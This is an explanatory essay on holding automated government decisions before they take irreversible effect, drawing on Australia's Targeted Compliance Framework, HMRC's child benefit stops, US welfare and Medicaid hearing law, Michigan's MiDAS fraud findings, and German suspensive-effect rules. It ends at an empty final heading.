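# Suspending automated decisions before irreversible action, and who may legitimately do it

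## What it means to suspend an automated decision

Suspending an automated decision means keeping it from taking effect after a computer system has made or proposed it. Long before computers, courts could freeze an official's order while they heard a challenge to it. But an automated system that stops benefits or sells shares can act on its own output immediately and thousands of times over, so no one has time to object unless someone builds in a delay. Governments, exchanges and armed forces have built in such delays in different ways, and have also given certain people the power to stop a system that is already running. Both practices raise the question of who should hold that power.

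For years, Australia cancelled some unemployment payments with no wait between the decision and the cancellation. Job seekers must agree to a plan, look for work and keep appointments. Since 2018, a largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has recorded whether they do. Repeated failures move a person into a "Penalty Zone", where the third failure ends the payment. The person must then wait four weeks and reapply. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the office that handles complaints about the federal government, an official first decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none and entered the failure on the computer, the system cancelled the payment immediately.

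In April 2022 the Australian Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the rule on cancelling income support. Officials now had to consider whether cancelling was the right response, for instance when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment whenever someone entered a failure to meet a requirement. Before the department stopped the practice in July 2024, 964 people lost payments that were already below the poverty line.

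A hold operates in the interval between a decision and its effect, and in this case there was no interval. If the software had waited for a second entry, an official would have had to decide whether to cancel, which is what Parliament wanted. In its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, calls this interval the "critical window" in which a person can still step in. It also warns that putting a person there does not by itself produce better decisions.

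The Australian case supports this. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefit, had a "human in the loop", meaning that a person had to act before an automated decision took effect. But that person decided only whether there was an excuse, and the software then went straight on to the cancellation.

### Four kinds of hold

1. Prior approval: every decision of a given kind waits until a named person or body approves it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards*, a guide from Britain's national institute for AI, gives the example of a physician who reviews every AI diagnosis before treatment.
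2. Hold on request: the wait begins when the affected person objects or appeals. A claimant appeals against a benefit cut, and the payments continue until the hearing.
3. Automatic halt: a stop begins when some measurement crosses a threshold, without anyone ordering it. An exchange's computers stop trading once prices have fallen by a set percentage.
4. Ordered shutdown: a person or authority with power over a running system commands it to stop. The head of Australia's employment department did so on 4 July 2024, when the department paused the cancellations.

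Prior approval and holds on request stop a decision before it takes effect. Halts and shutdowns come later, and whatever the system has already done stands until someone repairs it. An ordered shutdown also stops only what the order covers. The July 2024 pause covered cancellations under one section of the Australian statute, and the system then cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a different section, which the department did not pause until 24 September. The Australian government eventually used the blunter method of switching off the system itself. Garbutt-Young reported in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* that it would be down for several months for an upgrade. People usually call the technical means of a shutdown a kill switch, whether it blocks one account or cuts power to a data centre.

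Real arrangements mix the four. HMRC, the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2024 it ran a pilot that checked claimants against air travel records to find people who had moved abroad, and it expanded the checks in August 2025. It stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. By October it had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants, and according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), it later confirmed that 59% of them were eligible. Some had cancelled their trip, and others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided to stop each payment, so every case had a human in the loop.

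Since March 2026 a claimant whom the data flag has had a month to reply before HMRC stops paying. Everyone gets the month without asking, as with prior approval, but what happens afterwards depends on the claimant's response, as with a hold on request. (HMRC calls the stopping of payments a "suspension", which can confuse. The hold is the month in which the payments carry on.)

### Five questions about any hold

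Since the labels blur, it is more useful to ask the same things of every arrangement:

1. Who may suspend?
2. On what trigger?
3. For how long?
4. What is the default outcome, that is, does the decision lapse, proceed or stay on hold if nobody finishes the review in time?
5. Who reviews the suspender?

The Secretary, the department's most senior official, decided on the Australian pause. Legal advice triggered the decision, but the trigger worked badly. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the decisions in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have acted on the first warning but thought it had enough to act on by March.

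The pause had no fixed end. According to DEWR, the employment department, two parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026, one of which is the power to cancel the payments of people who fail to reconnect with the service within four weeks. The department expects to resume the rest in early 2027. Until then, job seekers' payments continue by default under the remaining provisions. HMRC's month has the opposite default, so a claimant who does not answer loses the payment and, after a second month without a reply, the entitlement.

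The DEWR Secretary, who paused parts of the Targeted Compliance Framework, also decides when to resume them. In DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the Secretary wrote that the paused provisions would resume "once I am satisfied" that they would operate lawfully. The Ombudsman can investigate and make recommendations, but its own recommendation left this judgement to the Secretary. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected together with other groups that sit on the department's reference group. They said that the rules now resumed had led to more than 80,000 payment cancellations in the year before the pause, and that the department had not answered their questions.

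### Irreversibility, and when a hold pays

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with far more harm or effort than waiting would involve. Most cases are of the second kind, so irreversibility is a matter of degree, and it grows with time. If an official restores a cancelled payment the next morning, the claimant has lost very little. After a month, the claimant may be behind on rent, and once a family has lost its home, back-payment will not restore it. HMRC restored and backdated 5,327 payments by mid-November 2025, within weeks of seeing the problem. The Australian department began sending invitations to claim compensation in October 2026, more than two years after it stopped the cancellations.

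Waiting costs something as well, so a hold is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. For a single decision, the condition is

e × c × H > r + d

where e is the error rate (the chance that the decision is wrong), c is the catch rate (the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer detects and stops), H is the harm of an irreversible error, r is the cost of the review and d is the cost of the delay. The left side is the harm that the hold can expect to prevent. The right side is what it costs, and every decision incurs that cost, including the great majority that were right all along.

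Suppose that 3% of decisions are wrong, an irreversible error does 5,000 worth of harm, and holding a decision costs 50, with 20 for the review and 30 for the delay. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors prevents 0.03 × 0.6 × 5,000 = 90 of harm per decision, so the hold is worthwhile. A reviewer who catches only 30% prevents 45, which is less than the hold costs. For the same system and the same stakes, the hold is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than a third of the errors.

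Catch rates are therefore worth measuring, and low ones are plausible, since research finds that human reviewers often defer to the machine. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of a domestic violence risk system in 95% of cases, which could mean that the system was nearly always right or that nobody was really checking. The Alan Turing Institute lists fatigue, bottlenecks and expense among the limits of human review, so pushing more cases through the same reviewers to lower r is likely to reduce the catch rate, c.

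In HMRC's 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before opening an enquiry and removed anyone who evidently still had a job in Britain. Of 4,183 matches, 1,938 turned out to be wrong, and the check removed 527 of those, or about 27%, assuming it never cleared someone who had in fact left. It therefore spared an eligible family in about one case out of eight, so it was worthwhile as long as the lasting harm from a wrongful stop was more than about eight times the cost of one check. HMRC then dropped the check from the start of the process because the experienced staff were not available and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary workers it used instead.

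The one-month wait also looks cheap by the same calculation. A month of child benefit for one child is about £117, and HMRC loses that only on claimants who prove ineligible, 38% of those in the first rollout, so the delay costs some £45 per case before HMRC recovers any of it. If half of the eligible claimants proved their eligibility within the month, the wait would prevent a wrongful stop in roughly three cases out of ten. Leaving review costs aside, it would be worthwhile if the lasting harm from a wrongful stop exceeded about £150. The 59% figure for eligible claimants may be somewhat too high, since HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, but the conclusion would hold even if the true share were a good deal lower.

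A weak reviewer can still be worth having if the hold covers only the riskier decisions. If two-thirds of the errors in the 3% example fall in an identifiable fifth of the cases, the error rate in that fifth is 10%, and even the reviewer who catches 30% of errors prevents 150 of harm per decision there. In the remaining cases, the same reviewer prevents less than 20 per decision, so it would be better to let those decisions through.

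The most serious limit of this arithmetic is that it adds together losses that fall on different people. The agency pays for the review and usually for the delay, while the claimant suffers the harm. An agency that counts only its own money will find hardly any hold worthwhile. HMRC estimated that its programme would return £14 for every £1 spent, but that kind of estimate includes only the fraud and error prevented, not what happens to eligible families. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wrote of the Australian delay that the department appeared to have chosen to pass the risk to job seekers instead of carrying it itself.

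Some protections must also be honoured whatever they cost. After April 2022, Australian job seekers were entitled to have an official consider their circumstances before cancelling their payments, and the department would still have had that duty even if it had shown that the consideration cost more than it saved. Where people have a right to a hearing or to a reasoned decision, the formula can help in choosing how to honour that right, but not in deciding whether to honour it.

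Delay can itself do irreversible harm. Suspending a decision to stop a family's payments keeps the family fed, but suspending a decision to start them leaves the family with nothing, and holding back an urgent medical alert may result in a death. In the last two cases, waiting is not the cautious choice, and a single average for d hides the few people for whom the delay is ruinous. Courts face this problem whenever someone asks for an interim order, and they have their own formula for weighing the harm on either side.

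### Who has the right to suspend

A hold can pass the test even when the person imposing it has no right to do so. Democratic legitimacy is the standing that a power has when it rests on authorisation by the people it governs, fair procedure and accountability for its use. Political scientists divide the idea into three parts, and *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) traces their origins. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, meaning the electorate has conferred the power, from output legitimacy, meaning its use solves problems people want solved. Vivien Schmidt later wrote about throughput legitimacy, which concerns the procedure for making and applying rules. In plainer words, the three parts are authorisation, results and procedure.

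A power can have legal authority but lack proper procedure. HMRC had legal authority to use the travel data, and a cross-government board had recommended the wider rollout. The first rollout had saved an estimated £60 million. But the procedure failed. Staff agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to drop the payroll check, and no single senior official was responsible for the programme. In Australia, the legal authority itself was missing. Parliament had authorised officials to cancel payments after considering the person's circumstances, but the software cancelled them without considering those circumstances.

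People may care less about authorisation for its own sake than the theory suggests. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which a 30% tax on participants' earnings went to one or more organisations on a list, and participants could pay for a say in the choice. They paid more for a larger say. Most also expected others to favour recipients they found acceptable, and the researchers concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to influence the result.

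A power to suspend automated decisions is hard to justify by its results, because an authority that shuts down a system can rarely prove what would have happened otherwise. A needless shutdown and a vital one may look much the same afterwards, so authorisation and procedure matter more. The EDPS sets out a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust" of the people who oversee automated systems. It includes fixed terms or rotation, decisions by more than one person, narrow mandates and decisions that can be challenged in court. Laux proposed these safeguards for human overseers, but the case for them is at least as strong for an official who can halt a system for years and alone decides when to restart it.

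## Welfare benefits that continue until a hearing

American welfare law lets people suspend some decisions that would hurt them. When an agency proposes to stop someone's benefits, that person can ask for a hearing, and in several programmes the agency must keep paying until the hearing is over. This right dates from a lawsuit that New York City welfare recipients brought in the 1960s, when caseworkers made such decisions by hand. It works only if people receive a notice, understand it and reply in time. In Michigan, many did not after a computer began sending the notices.

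### Goldberg v. Kelly: why back pay was not enough

The twenty named plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) had lost their welfare payments or were about to. Officials had stopped payments to one of them, Juan DeJesus, because he refused counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. At the time, the city could stop payments without notice or a hearing. It restored his the day after he filed his complaint, although nobody had settled whether he used drugs.

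After the plaintiffs sued, the city adopted its own procedure for delaying a cutoff. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree that the payments should stop. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review, in writing, and the payments continued until that official decided. Recipients could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped, and those who won received the payments they had missed. State rules required that hearing within ten working days of a request, but lawyers conceded in court that officials did not meet the time limits.

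New York already waited before stopping payments and had someone review the decision. The dispute was over whether a written review was enough, and the Court held that it was not. Many recipients could not write well enough to make their case, and the caseworker who might have spoken for them was usually the one who had gathered the evidence against them. Before payments stop, a recipient must be able to appear in person, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person deciding must be impartial, must have had no part in the original decision and must give reasons. The hearing can be informal, and a state that keeps paying until its full hearing does not need to hold an earlier one.

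Welfare recipients have nothing else to live on, so wrongly stopping a recipient's benefits takes away "the very means by which to live while he waits". The city had argued that back pay was a sufficient remedy, but money that arrives months later cannot feed anyone before then. The Court added that someone who has to find food every day is in a poor position to fight a bureaucracy. Stopping benefits before a hearing therefore makes an error more harmful and less likely to be corrected. The Court accepted that officials may sometimes act first and hold the hearing later when waiting would endanger the public, for example when they seize spoiled food.

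Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that judges had no authority to impose this hold. In his view, the Constitution contained nothing about welfare hearings, the majority had enacted its own idea of fairness, and the choice belonged to elected legislatures. The majority answered that legislatures had already made welfare an entitlement for everyone who qualified, so an official who stopped it was taking away something the law had granted. Black also predicted that if governments could not easily remove recipients, they would investigate applicants exhaustively before enrolling them. That would move the hardship to people still waiting for their first payment, who have no benefits to continue.

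### Mathews v. Eldridge: three factors

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court refused by six votes to two to extend the rule to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire, and a state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency then told him that he no longer appeared to be disabled and explained why. He replied that it already had enough evidence of his disability. His payments ended that July, and he sued for a hearing before any cut-off.

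To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to weigh three factors:

1. The private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose.
2. The risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the money and staff that the additional safeguards would take.

These correspond closely to the condition for a worthwhile hold. The first is the harm an error does, the second covers the error rate and the catch rate, and the third covers the burden of review and delay. But judges weigh them without numbers, and for a whole programme at once.

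Disability benefits differed from welfare on all three factors. Welfare goes only to people without other means, whereas disability insurance goes to disabled workers whatever their savings or family income, so the Court expected wrongly stopping disability payments to do less harm. It also thought a hearing would catch fewer errors. Welfare cases often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth, but disability cases depend mostly on doctors' reports, which a reviewer can judge on paper. As for cost, nearly everyone would ask for a hearing if payments continued until then, and the Court warned that the money might come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

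The first factor is the weakest part of the Court's reasoning. The Court conceded that claimants waited more than a year for a hearing and a decision. In 1965 the families of disabled workers had mean liquid assets of $4,862, but the median was only $940, so many families could not have lasted a year on what they had. Some of the poorest also received a separate need-based benefit, which offered a hearing before a cut-off.

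The parties also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Officials or judges had reversed 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions, but the overall reversal rate was 3.3%. Neither figure measures the error rate, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who do not, and the lower figure counts every mistake that nobody appealed as a correct decision. Some reversals also reflected evidence that the first official never saw, since 30% to 40% of appeals involved a new medical examination. The Court called the figures relevant but did not rely on them.

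### How the hold works in Medicaid

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, follows the welfare rule. The version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* in force in July 2026 still requires state hearings to meet the standards of *Goldberg*. A typical case goes like this:

1. Notice. The agency writes at least ten days before the "date of action", the day on which it intends to end or reduce the cover. The letter must give the reasons and the legal basis, and explain how to get a hearing and when the cover continues in the meantime. Five days are enough if the agency has facts that point to probable fraud and has verified them, if possible, through a second source.
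2. Request. The person asks for a hearing before the date of action.
3. Continued cover. The agency may not end or reduce services until there is a decision.
4. Hearing. An impartial official with no direct part in the original decision hears the case. The person may see the file, bring witnesses and question the agency's.
5. Decision. The agency must ordinarily finish within 90 days of the request. If the person wins, the cover goes on. If the agency wins, the cover ends and the state may try to recover what the extra services cost.

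Perkins writes in *Recoupment Following an Adverse Medicaid Appeal*, a guide for advocates, that the state can recover only the cost of services it continued because of the appeal. A state that recovers this cost must warn people of this when they ask for the hearing.

Whether cover continues depends on when the person requests a hearing. If the agency writes on 1 June that cover will end on 11 June, a request on 9 June keeps the cover in place, and the hearing decision is due by 7 September. If the person asks on 20 June, the agency may restore the cover but does not have to. A state may accept requests for up to 90 days, so someone who asks in August may still get a hearing but will probably have no cover while waiting.

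Within the first ten days, the claimant can suspend the decision without anyone's permission, much as an objection suspends most official orders in Germany. Under the Medicaid rules, the agency also keeps paying for cover if it misses its deadline, whereas under the disability rules that Eldridge challenged, a slow agency kept the money while the claimant waited.

The hold has two gaps that matter for automated decisions. An agency need not warn people if it does not know where they are and the post office has returned their mail. It may also end coverage before the decision if the hearing shows that the only dispute is about law or policy, because the hearing exists to settle facts. Software applies the same rule to everyone, so an agency might describe a faulty calculation as its policy and stop paying everyone affected.

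Congress added a shorter hold in July 2025, when it required states to introduce work requirements for many adults on Medicaid by January 2027. States must first look for proof of work in payroll records and other data. If they find none, they must send a notice and continue coverage for 30 days while the person responds. As with the month HMRC allows for child benefit, a person who does not reply loses the benefit, but keeps the right to a hearing.

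### MiDAS: a hold that existed mostly on paper

Michigan's unemployment agency also had notices, deadlines and appeals. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which could find people guilty of fraud without a staff member looking at the case. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the stages as a flag, a questionnaire, a finding, a demand for payment and, if the person didn't pay, seizure.

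Some cases began with an objection from a former employer. Others began when MiDAS compared benefits with wages, spreading a person's earnings evenly over the 13 weeks of a quarter. The dissenting judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, gave the example of a woman who draws benefits in January, then finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS would record earnings of $100 for every week of the quarter, including those in January, and treat her January benefits as improper.

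The agency then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether she had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer if it was "No". It also asked why she had believed she was entitled to benefits and offered eight possible answers. Choosing "I needed the money" led to a finding of fraud, as did not replying within 10 days, or 14 for people who dealt with the agency on paper. Only the answer "Other" took the case out of the automatic process altogether. According to the US Department of Labor, most of the automated fraud findings resulted from people not replying.

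After the finding, the agency sent letters announcing the fraud, the repayment and a penalty of up to four times the benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo had to repay $7,095 and faced a penalty of $28,380. People had 30 days to protest. If they neither protested nor paid, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. It took $5,983.71 from another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, between May 2014 and July 2016.

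The notice was the weakest step. The software searched back six years, so many letters went to addresses that people had left, and thousands came back. Other notices went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they were no longer claiming benefits. The letters gave a telephone number for questions, but the state's auditor found that the agency had left more than 90% of calls to it unanswered.

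Even a timely protest did not always stop the seizure. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and appealed online within the deadline. The agency sent his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, before anyone had decided his protest, the agency took his tax refund. That September it concluded he had been eligible all along, and it later returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) records this sequence. Under the Medicaid rules, his protest would have blocked any action until the decision.

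Staff could also decide MiDAS cases, but they used the same decision rules as the software, so the lack of human involvement does not fully explain what went wrong. CSG, a consulting company that worked on the project, had recommended that examiners review the system's proposed decisions. It also proposed requiring a manager's approval only when an examiner disagreed with the software, which would have given examiners with many cases a good reason to agree.

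### How often MiDAS was wrong

The error rate people usually quote, 93%, comes from an early state review of 22,427 automated findings. The final review, reported in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 fraud penalties from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the software alone had decided and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had worked on.

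Many people in the 85% of cases that were reversed still owed money. The agency said that most had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone. MiDAS could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake, and a mistake did not carry the fourfold penalty. In other cases the agency lacked proof. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on part of the review, attributed 72% of its reversals to the averaging of wages. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not.

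The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the investigators helped. The review covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out claimants whom investigators had cleared, and the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. Still, nearly half of the reviewed penalties that followed an investigator's involvement were wrong.

The agency stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based only on a discrepancy found by a computer, which gives claimants something like the right to human intervention in European data protection law. The state had money at stake. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund for penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. It also reported that the legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance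 the budget. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### When the decision took effect

Judges disagreed about whether MiDAS had deprived people of a hearing, because they disagreed about when its decisions took effect. In the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the plaintiffs alleged that the system ended people's right to benefits immediately and took their money without giving them a chance to respond. The judges let the case go ahead because *Goldberg* had long forbidden that. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that all four had stopped drawing benefits before the fraud findings. The agency had taken their money months or years later, after sending letters and allowing 30 days to protest. The majority held that no earlier ruling clearly condemned such a procedure, so the two officials still in the case were immune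 from suit. It did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional, and called the programme "difficult to defend as a matter of policy". Claims against two contractors were still pending.

The dissenting judge thought that a hearing after the agency's finding came too late, because the finding had already done the harm by disqualifying people from benefits and fixing their debt. The majority had the stronger argument on form, since people had time to object before anyone lost money. But that time did not help someone whose letter had gone to an old address. The majority set that problem aside because nobody had shown that these two officials were responsible for delivering the letters.

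The same reasoning helped the claimants in the state courts. Bauserman had sued within six months of losing his refund, but more than six months after the fraud finding. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the harm occurred when the agency took the money, so his suit was on time. In 2022 it held 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages over such violations of the state constitution. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that the ruling covered about 40,000 workers. The state settled that October for $20 million.

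Hearings could not correct the unlawful calculation behind Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2015 and 2019 the government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and demanded repayment when the average exceeded what they had reported. A tribunal cancelled some of the debts on appeal, but the government kept averaging everyone else's income until lawsuits forced it to stop in 2019. In September 2025 it agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation, on top of A$112 million from a 2020 settlement.

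### What hearings cost, and who never asks

The most obvious cost of holding a hearing before the cut-off is money paid to people who turn out to be ineligible. The Supreme Court accepted in *Goldberg* that governments would probably never get it back. The amount depends mainly on how long hearings take. If half of the people who request a hearing lose, and hearings take three months, the agency pays an average of a month and a half of undue benefits per request. If hearings take a year, as in Eldridge's time, the average is six months. An agency that must keep paying can reduce this cost by deciding faster, which gives it a strong incentive to do so.

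Caseload is a harder problem, since software can produce findings much faster than judges can hear appeals. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of Michigan's roughly 67,700 fraud cases from the MiDAS period. If everyone had appealed, judges would have had nearly fourteen times as many cases. Medicaid's rules allow a single hearing for many people when the only question is about law or policy, which would suit a dispute over wage averaging. A group hearing would not settle whether each person had intended to deceive the agency.

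But the same figures are also the best evidence against relying on requests. New York had defended its procedure partly by arguing that most people accept a termination without challenge, which saves the cost of a hearing. In Michigan about 93% of the fraud cases went unchallenged, and when the agency finally reviewed them, it reversed 70%. Some people had never seen the letters, and others may have seen them but not understood the accusation. In Medicaid, the risk of having to repay the cost of treatment may deter some people who would have won.

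A hold that begins only when someone objects therefore protects the people who are best at dealing with bureaucracies. Giving everyone more time helps only those who know there is a deadline. Sending the case to a member of staff when nobody replies would do more good. With an error rate of 85%, even a reviewer who caught only 30% of the wrong findings would have spared someone a fraud penalty in about one case in four. Michigan's agency now has trained staff decide every fraud case, and they contact the claimant or the employer if they need more information.

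## Appeals that stop a government decision from taking effect

Under the Medicaid rules, a person who asks for a hearing in time keeps their cover. German law offers similar protection against most official orders. If an authority orders someone to close a restaurant or demolish a garage, that person's objection stops the authority from carrying out the order. Lawyers call this suspensive effect. The person does not have to persuade a judge first or show a good chance of winning, so this kind of hold is very easy to obtain and also easy to abuse.

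### Objections and exceptions in German law

Under section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure (Gesetze im Internet, 2026), both an objection to the authority and a lawsuit suspend the decision. People usually object first, and if the authority rejects the objection, they have a month to sue. The deadline starts only when the authority has explained in writing where to bring the challenge and by when. If the authority leaves this out or gets it wrong, the person has a year. Someone who misses a deadline through no fault of their own can ask to have it reopened. Rules like these would have helped some of the people in Michigan whose fraud notices went to old addresses.

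Suspension protects only what a person already has. If an authority refuses a building permit, suspending the refusal does not grant one, so the applicant has to ask a court for an interim order.

An objection does not suspend a decision in four situations:

1. The authority is demanding taxes, fees or other public charges.
2. A police officer gives an order that cannot wait.
3. A federal or state statute removes the suspension. Legislators have done this in particular for lawsuits by third parties, such as neighbours, against investments, federal transport routes and mobile networks.
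4. The authority orders "immediate execution" because the public interest, or the overriding interest of someone involved, requires it.

The exception for statutes has no fixed limit. *AufnG*, a Bavarian act on accommodating asylum seekers, removes suspensive effect from lawsuits against several kinds of decision. Social benefits come under a parallel code with a similar general rule, but a federal statute exempts decisions that withdraw or reduce the basic benefit for job seekers. German law therefore lets these decisions take effect during an appeal, in much the same situation where the American court in *Goldberg v. Kelly* required a hold.

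An authority that orders immediate execution must explain in writing why this particular decision cannot wait. It can omit the explanation only for an emergency measure that it labels as such, for example when someone's life or health is in danger. The person affected can then ask a court to bring the suspension back, even before filing the lawsuit. The court "restores" the suspension if the authority removed it and "orders" it if a statute removed it. If the authority has already acted, the court can tell it to undo what it has done. The court can also set a time limit or require the person to put up money as security, and can change its ruling at any time.

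VG Regensburg (2025), a Bavarian administrative court, restored the suspension of an order revoking a doctor's licence after her conviction for issuing false health certificates. The court held that the conviction alone did not justify enforcing the order immediately, because this would bar her from her profession before her lawsuit was decided and might irreparably damage her career. The authority also had to expect her to commit further violations during the lawsuit that would probably endanger patients' health.

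A suspension can be lifted and restored several times before any court decides the main question. *Stattgebender Kammerbeschluss* (2020), a ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), concerned a man from Macedonia who had lived in Germany since he was five and ran a flooring business. He was serving three and a half years for stabbing someone in a shopping centre. In August 2019 the city of Bremen ordered his expulsion. He sued, which suspended the order, and the city responded by ordering immediate enforcement. In January 2020 the administrative court restored the suspension because it could not yet tell who would win and wanted to question him in person. In March a higher court sided with the city, holding that the file already contained enough information to decide.

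The Constitutional Court overturned that ruling in August. The higher court had reasoned that the man could find himself in the same situation again at any time. The Constitutional Court found this far-fetched, because he would have to become the victim of another crime, run into the offender months later and have the offender approach him. It also criticised the higher court for not considering that prison and the threat to his business might have deterred him. By then the hold had started, then ended and resumed twice, within about a year, and nobody had finally decided whether the expulsion was lawful.

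### How much of this the constitution requires

Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, gives anyone whose rights a public authority has violated access to the courts. It does not mention suspension, but the Constitutional Court tied suspension to this right in two decisions in the summer of 1973. One concerned two Palestinians whom the authorities wanted to expel after the attack on the Munich Olympics. The Court held that a right to go to court is of little use if the authority has already done something that no judgment can reverse. The heavier the burden a decision imposes and the harder that burden is to undo, the stronger the person's claim to have the decision suspended. An authority that wants to act at once needs a special public interest in speed, in addition to the reasons for the decision itself.

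The Bundesverfassungsgericht later said that courts must, as far as possible, prevent an authority from creating accomplished facts that nobody can undo if its measure turns out to be unlawful. The phrase "as far as possible" leaves considerable room for exceptions. In 1973 the Court called the automatic suspension in section 80 a fitting expression of the constitutional guarantee, but added that the constitution does not guarantee such suspension in every case.

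Parliament can reverse the default. In a 2015 prison case, the Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted that a statute may let prison authorities carry out their measures immediately as a rule, provided that a court can review them effectively at the interim stage. That review must cover both the facts and the law and come in time. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Verletzung der Rechtsschutzgarantie durch den Ermittlungsrichter* (2023) concerned the operator of an online news portal who had asked a judge to seal a storage device seized by investigators. The judge left the urgent request undecided for months, although sealing the device would be of little use once the police had read its contents. The delay violated Article 19(4).

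The constitution requires a real opportunity to obtain a hold from a court before irreversible harm occurs, and an authority that will not wait must have a good reason. Whether the hold begins automatically depends mostly on statute. Irreversible harm does not guarantee a hold. In a case about an official inspection, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2017) accepted that some effects would be irreversible but still refused an interim order, because carrying out official measures usually involves some disadvantage.

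Germany has also restricted the guarantee in the constitution itself. Since 1993, Article 16a has allowed authorities to remove asylum seekers who arrive through certain safe countries, even if they appeal. For applicants whose home country the law lists as safe, courts may suspend removal only if they seriously doubt that it is lawful. The Constitutional Court upheld these changes in 1996. According to the ruling's headnotes, reprinted in Blätter, the rule on safe home countries narrows the procedure attached to the right of asylum but does not exclude anyone from the right. Parliament amended the constitution to make these changes, which suggests that an ordinary statute could not have taken the power of suspension away from judges.

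Austria's constitution seems to require more. Its Constitutional Court (Verfassungsgerichtshof) struck down a 1992 statute that denied suspensive effect to every appeal against certain expulsions. The statute made no exceptions, even when an expulsion was not urgent, so the person appealing always bore all the consequences of a decision that might be unlawful.

In France, by contrast, a lawsuit does not suspend a government decision unless a court orders it or a statute provides for it, under Article L4 of the Conseil d'État's *Code of Administrative Justice* (2014). According to *Issues raised by the case law on administrative suspension*, such an order requires urgency and an argument that raises serious doubt about whether the decision is lawful. Similarly, under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a petition against a shutdown order would not suspend the order.

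### When a computer makes the whole decision

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to fully automate a decision if a law or regulation permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. An authority may therefore use a computer to calculate a fee, but not to decide whether closing a restaurant would be proportionate.

A fully automated decision is legally an ordinary administrative decision, and section 80 does not distinguish between decisions by people and decisions by machines. An objection suspends either kind unless an exception applies. An exception often applies to automated decisions, because decisions without discretion are frequently demands for money. For example, German law allows fully automated tax assessments and fully automated bills for the public broadcasting licence fee, and people generally have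 to pay both while they object.

Automation can also remove protections that come before the decision. An authority that uses automatic equipment may skip the hearing and, in many cases, the written reasons. It must still consider relevant facts that a person reports and the program does not cover, but someone has to notice them. If nobody does, an official may not look at the case until the person files an objection.

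An order for immediate execution is harder to automate, since the authority must weigh the interests in the individual case and explain why the decision cannot wait. Most German lawyers do not regard the order as a separate administrative decision, so section 35a does not strictly apply to it. But a standard paragraph added by software to every letter would probably not satisfy the duty to give reasons. Courts accept fairly uniform reasons where the danger is always the same, such as when an unfit driver loses a licence.

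### Appeals against expulsion

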